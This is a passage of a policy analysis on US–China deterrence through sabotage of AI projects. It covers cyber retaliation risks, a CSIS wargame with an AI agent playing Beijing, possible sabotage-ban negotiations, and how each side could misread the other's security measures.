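In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes show that a government fighting the United States may target American companies' data centres in other countries. American companies have planned large AI data centres in the Gulf, where they would be much easier to hit than in Texas. Hu applies the same logic in listing targets in the Asia-Pacific region. But Iran was already at war, and there is no sign that it was trying to slow American AI research, so the strikes are poor evidence of how China would respond to a cyber attack that killed nobody.

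Retaliation in kind is more likely, and Chinese hackers may already have some of the access it would require. The security company Palo Alto Networks found 25 operations against at least 19 American organisations in August and September 2026, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. The targets included advanced chipmaking. At one company the intruders created unauthorised administrator accounts, which would have let them return later and could also be useful for sabotage. Palo Alto Networks thought that one person or a small team of Chinese speakers was responsible, using an AI system for most of the work, and had medium confidence that the motive was intelligence-gathering linked to China.

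In August the Justice Department seized internet domains that it said a company in Nanjing had used for hacking. It said the company's customers included China's intelligence services and armed forces. *Atac cibernetic masiv în SUA*, by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, reports that the hackers got into three Energy Department laboratories in 2024. The Chinese embassy replied that China opposes all cyber attacks and accused Washington of using the subject to smear it.

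China could also retaliate against ports, power or water, using access like Volt Typhoon's. In *Red Kraken*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) describes testing a case of this kind with members of two House committees on 21 July 2026. A bipartisan group played Washington, and an AI agent, also called Red Kraken, played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

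The scenario was a crisis over Taiwan in the summer of 2027. Chinese forces were holding exercises that effectively quarantined the island, and Beijing wanted to slow the American deployment. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among 10 targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved newer weaknesses, such as stolen credentials and the manipulation of AI systems. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens on it than the other.

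| Move | What the Americans did | What the AI agent did |
|---|---|---|
| First | Spread their defences across old and new targets | Concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days |
| Second | Protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed | Attacked ports again, along with logistics software and IT suppliers |
| Third | Continued to defend many targets | Attacked undefended AI logistics software and corrupted the data behind decisions |

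CSIS concluded that Beijing could gain valuable time without doing permanent damage. If China responded to the sabotage of a laboratory this way, both countries would be trying to delay each other, but the American public would notice a closed port much sooner than the Chinese public would notice a spoiled training run.

But the rules made some Chinese success very likely. Suppose each side had 20 tokens (an invented number) and the Americans put two on each of ten targets. The agent could then win four targets by placing five tokens on each. However the Americans arranged their tokens, at least one target would have two or fewer, so an attacker who could see the defences would always win somewhere. CSIS says the game showed how well an agent can mimic Beijing, but there were no real Chinese decisions to compare the agent's with. The agent had learned from detected operations, which may not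 be typical. It also had to attack, so the game could not show whether Chinese leaders would choose to.

### Negotiate limits

Lin accused the United States of preparing sabotage, but in the same remarks he said the two countries should take the lead in observing international rules in cyberspace. Such an offer is easy to make, but American diplomats can test it.

China also has people who could work out the details. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose leading figures include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. They have credibly claimed the government's support, although their exact relationship with it is unclear. They could explore an idea with American experts before either government had to endorse it.

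The two sides may disagree about what belongs on the agenda. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* describes an influential group of Chinese scholars who see nuclear weapons as only one of many factors in stability, and who therefore think nuclear talks should cover other subjects too. Another group defines stability more narrowly, as having little incentive to launch a nuclear attack or join an arms race, which is close to the original American idea. Negotiators who share the first group's view would probably want to discuss chip controls along with any limit on AI. Chen also lists foreign technology controls among the dangers to China.

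One possible agreement would ban sabotage. India and Pakistan signed a pact in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of the sites every January. A similar pact for AI data centres could reassure the US and China and remove one reason to hurry. It would be hard to enforce against covert cyber attacks, since a state could break it and blame a software fault. It would also remove the threat MAIM depends on, so Hendrycks and Khoja would presumably want limits on dangerous AI research in return. Gao's interpretation of Chen suggests that foreign inspectors would be the hardest part for Beijing to accept.

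Negotiation could still give Washington more than the other responses, because China would be restraining itself. American companies would almost certainly have to accept limits too.

### How protection could lead to missile strikes

*Against racing to AGI* warns that better protection against hackers could leave a government relying on missiles to sabotage a rival's AI programme. Whether new security at Chinese laboratories would push Washington towards missiles depends on how much the president fears a Chinese breakthrough.

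The earlier formula can show the effect, again with invented numbers. A cyber attack has a 40% chance of causing a six-month delay before the new security and a 15% chance afterwards, with an expected cost of 21 in both cases. A missile strike has an 80% chance of causing a 12-month delay, with an expected cost of 340. The table gives Washington's expected gain minus the cost.

| Value of each month of delay | Cyber attack before new security | Cyber attack after new security | Missile strike |
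|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | −12 | −244 |
| 40 | 75 | 15 | 44 |

When a month of delay is worth 10, better security leads Washington to leave the laboratory alone. When it is worth 40, better security makes a missile strike the most attractive choice, even though the strike itself is no better than before. A harm of 340 would be far too low for a strike that might lead to nuclear war, and a sensible president would probably reject it for that reason. The danger is that a president who believes the alternative is permanent Chinese domination might order it anyway.

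Isolating a network stops hackers but does nothing against a missile. Dispersal weakens both kinds of attack, since a president would have to order strikes on several sites in China instead of one. Moving data centres west would create more sites, but each would be further from large cities, and Hendrycks and colleagues think an enemy would find remote sites easier to contemplate attacking. Beijing would be safest from missiles if it combined dispersal with some openness about what the sites were doing, but that openness would help hackers choose their targets.

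### How each side could misread the other

Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fortifying a dangerous project as a sign of bad intentions. But Chinese laboratories have ordinary reasons to improve their security, such as the threat from foreign spies, criminals and AI systems that find software flaws. If American analysts saw a laboratory isolate its network and switch to Chinese chips, they could not tell whether it was hiding a bid for superintelligence or following Chen's advice.

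Chinese analysts would have a similar problem interpreting American precautions. After its exercise, CSIS recommended that suppliers to the American armed forces keep backups that nobody can alter and practise restoring earlier versions of their AI models. These measures are sensible protection against hackers, but a country might also take them before starting an exchange of sabotage.

Officials could also mistake accidents for retaliation. In the second half of 2026 the CIA and at least two other American intelligence agencies discovered a breach of an unclassified system, and early signs pointed to China. Around the same time, the NSA's most highly classified internal network failed for several days, and a fault in air traffic control stopped take-offs across the country for hours. The director of national intelligence said a bad software update had probably caused the NSA's failure, according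 to *חשד למתקפת סייבר סינית על ה-CIA*, a report by the Israeli news site ynet. If the United States had sabotaged a Chinese laboratory a week earlier, American officials would have found that explanation much harder to believe and might have retaliated for an attack that never happened.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia, Iran and North Korea have few advanced AI projects, so the United States could gain little by threatening to sabotage those projects. They also have less to fear from an American policy of answering sabotage with sabotage. The United States would have to threaten something else they value.

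Russia, Iran and North Korea have different reasons for attacking American AI projects. Russia's leaders might fear an American monopoly on superintelligence that would make their nuclear weapons useless. Iran has a more immediate motive, since American forces have reportedly used AI to choose targets there. North Korea's hackers often steal money, and North Koreans have taken remote jobs at American companies under false identities, so its government might prefer to rob an AI company or sell access to it rather than sabotage it.

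Any of the three powers could also start a fight between the other two, by accident or on purpose. The hackers who breached the CIA's system apparently used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer had publicly released in July. American officials cited this as one sign that China might be responsible, but anyone could have used the tool. If Russian hackers used Chinese software to damage an American training run, the United States might blame China and attack a Chinese laboratory in return.
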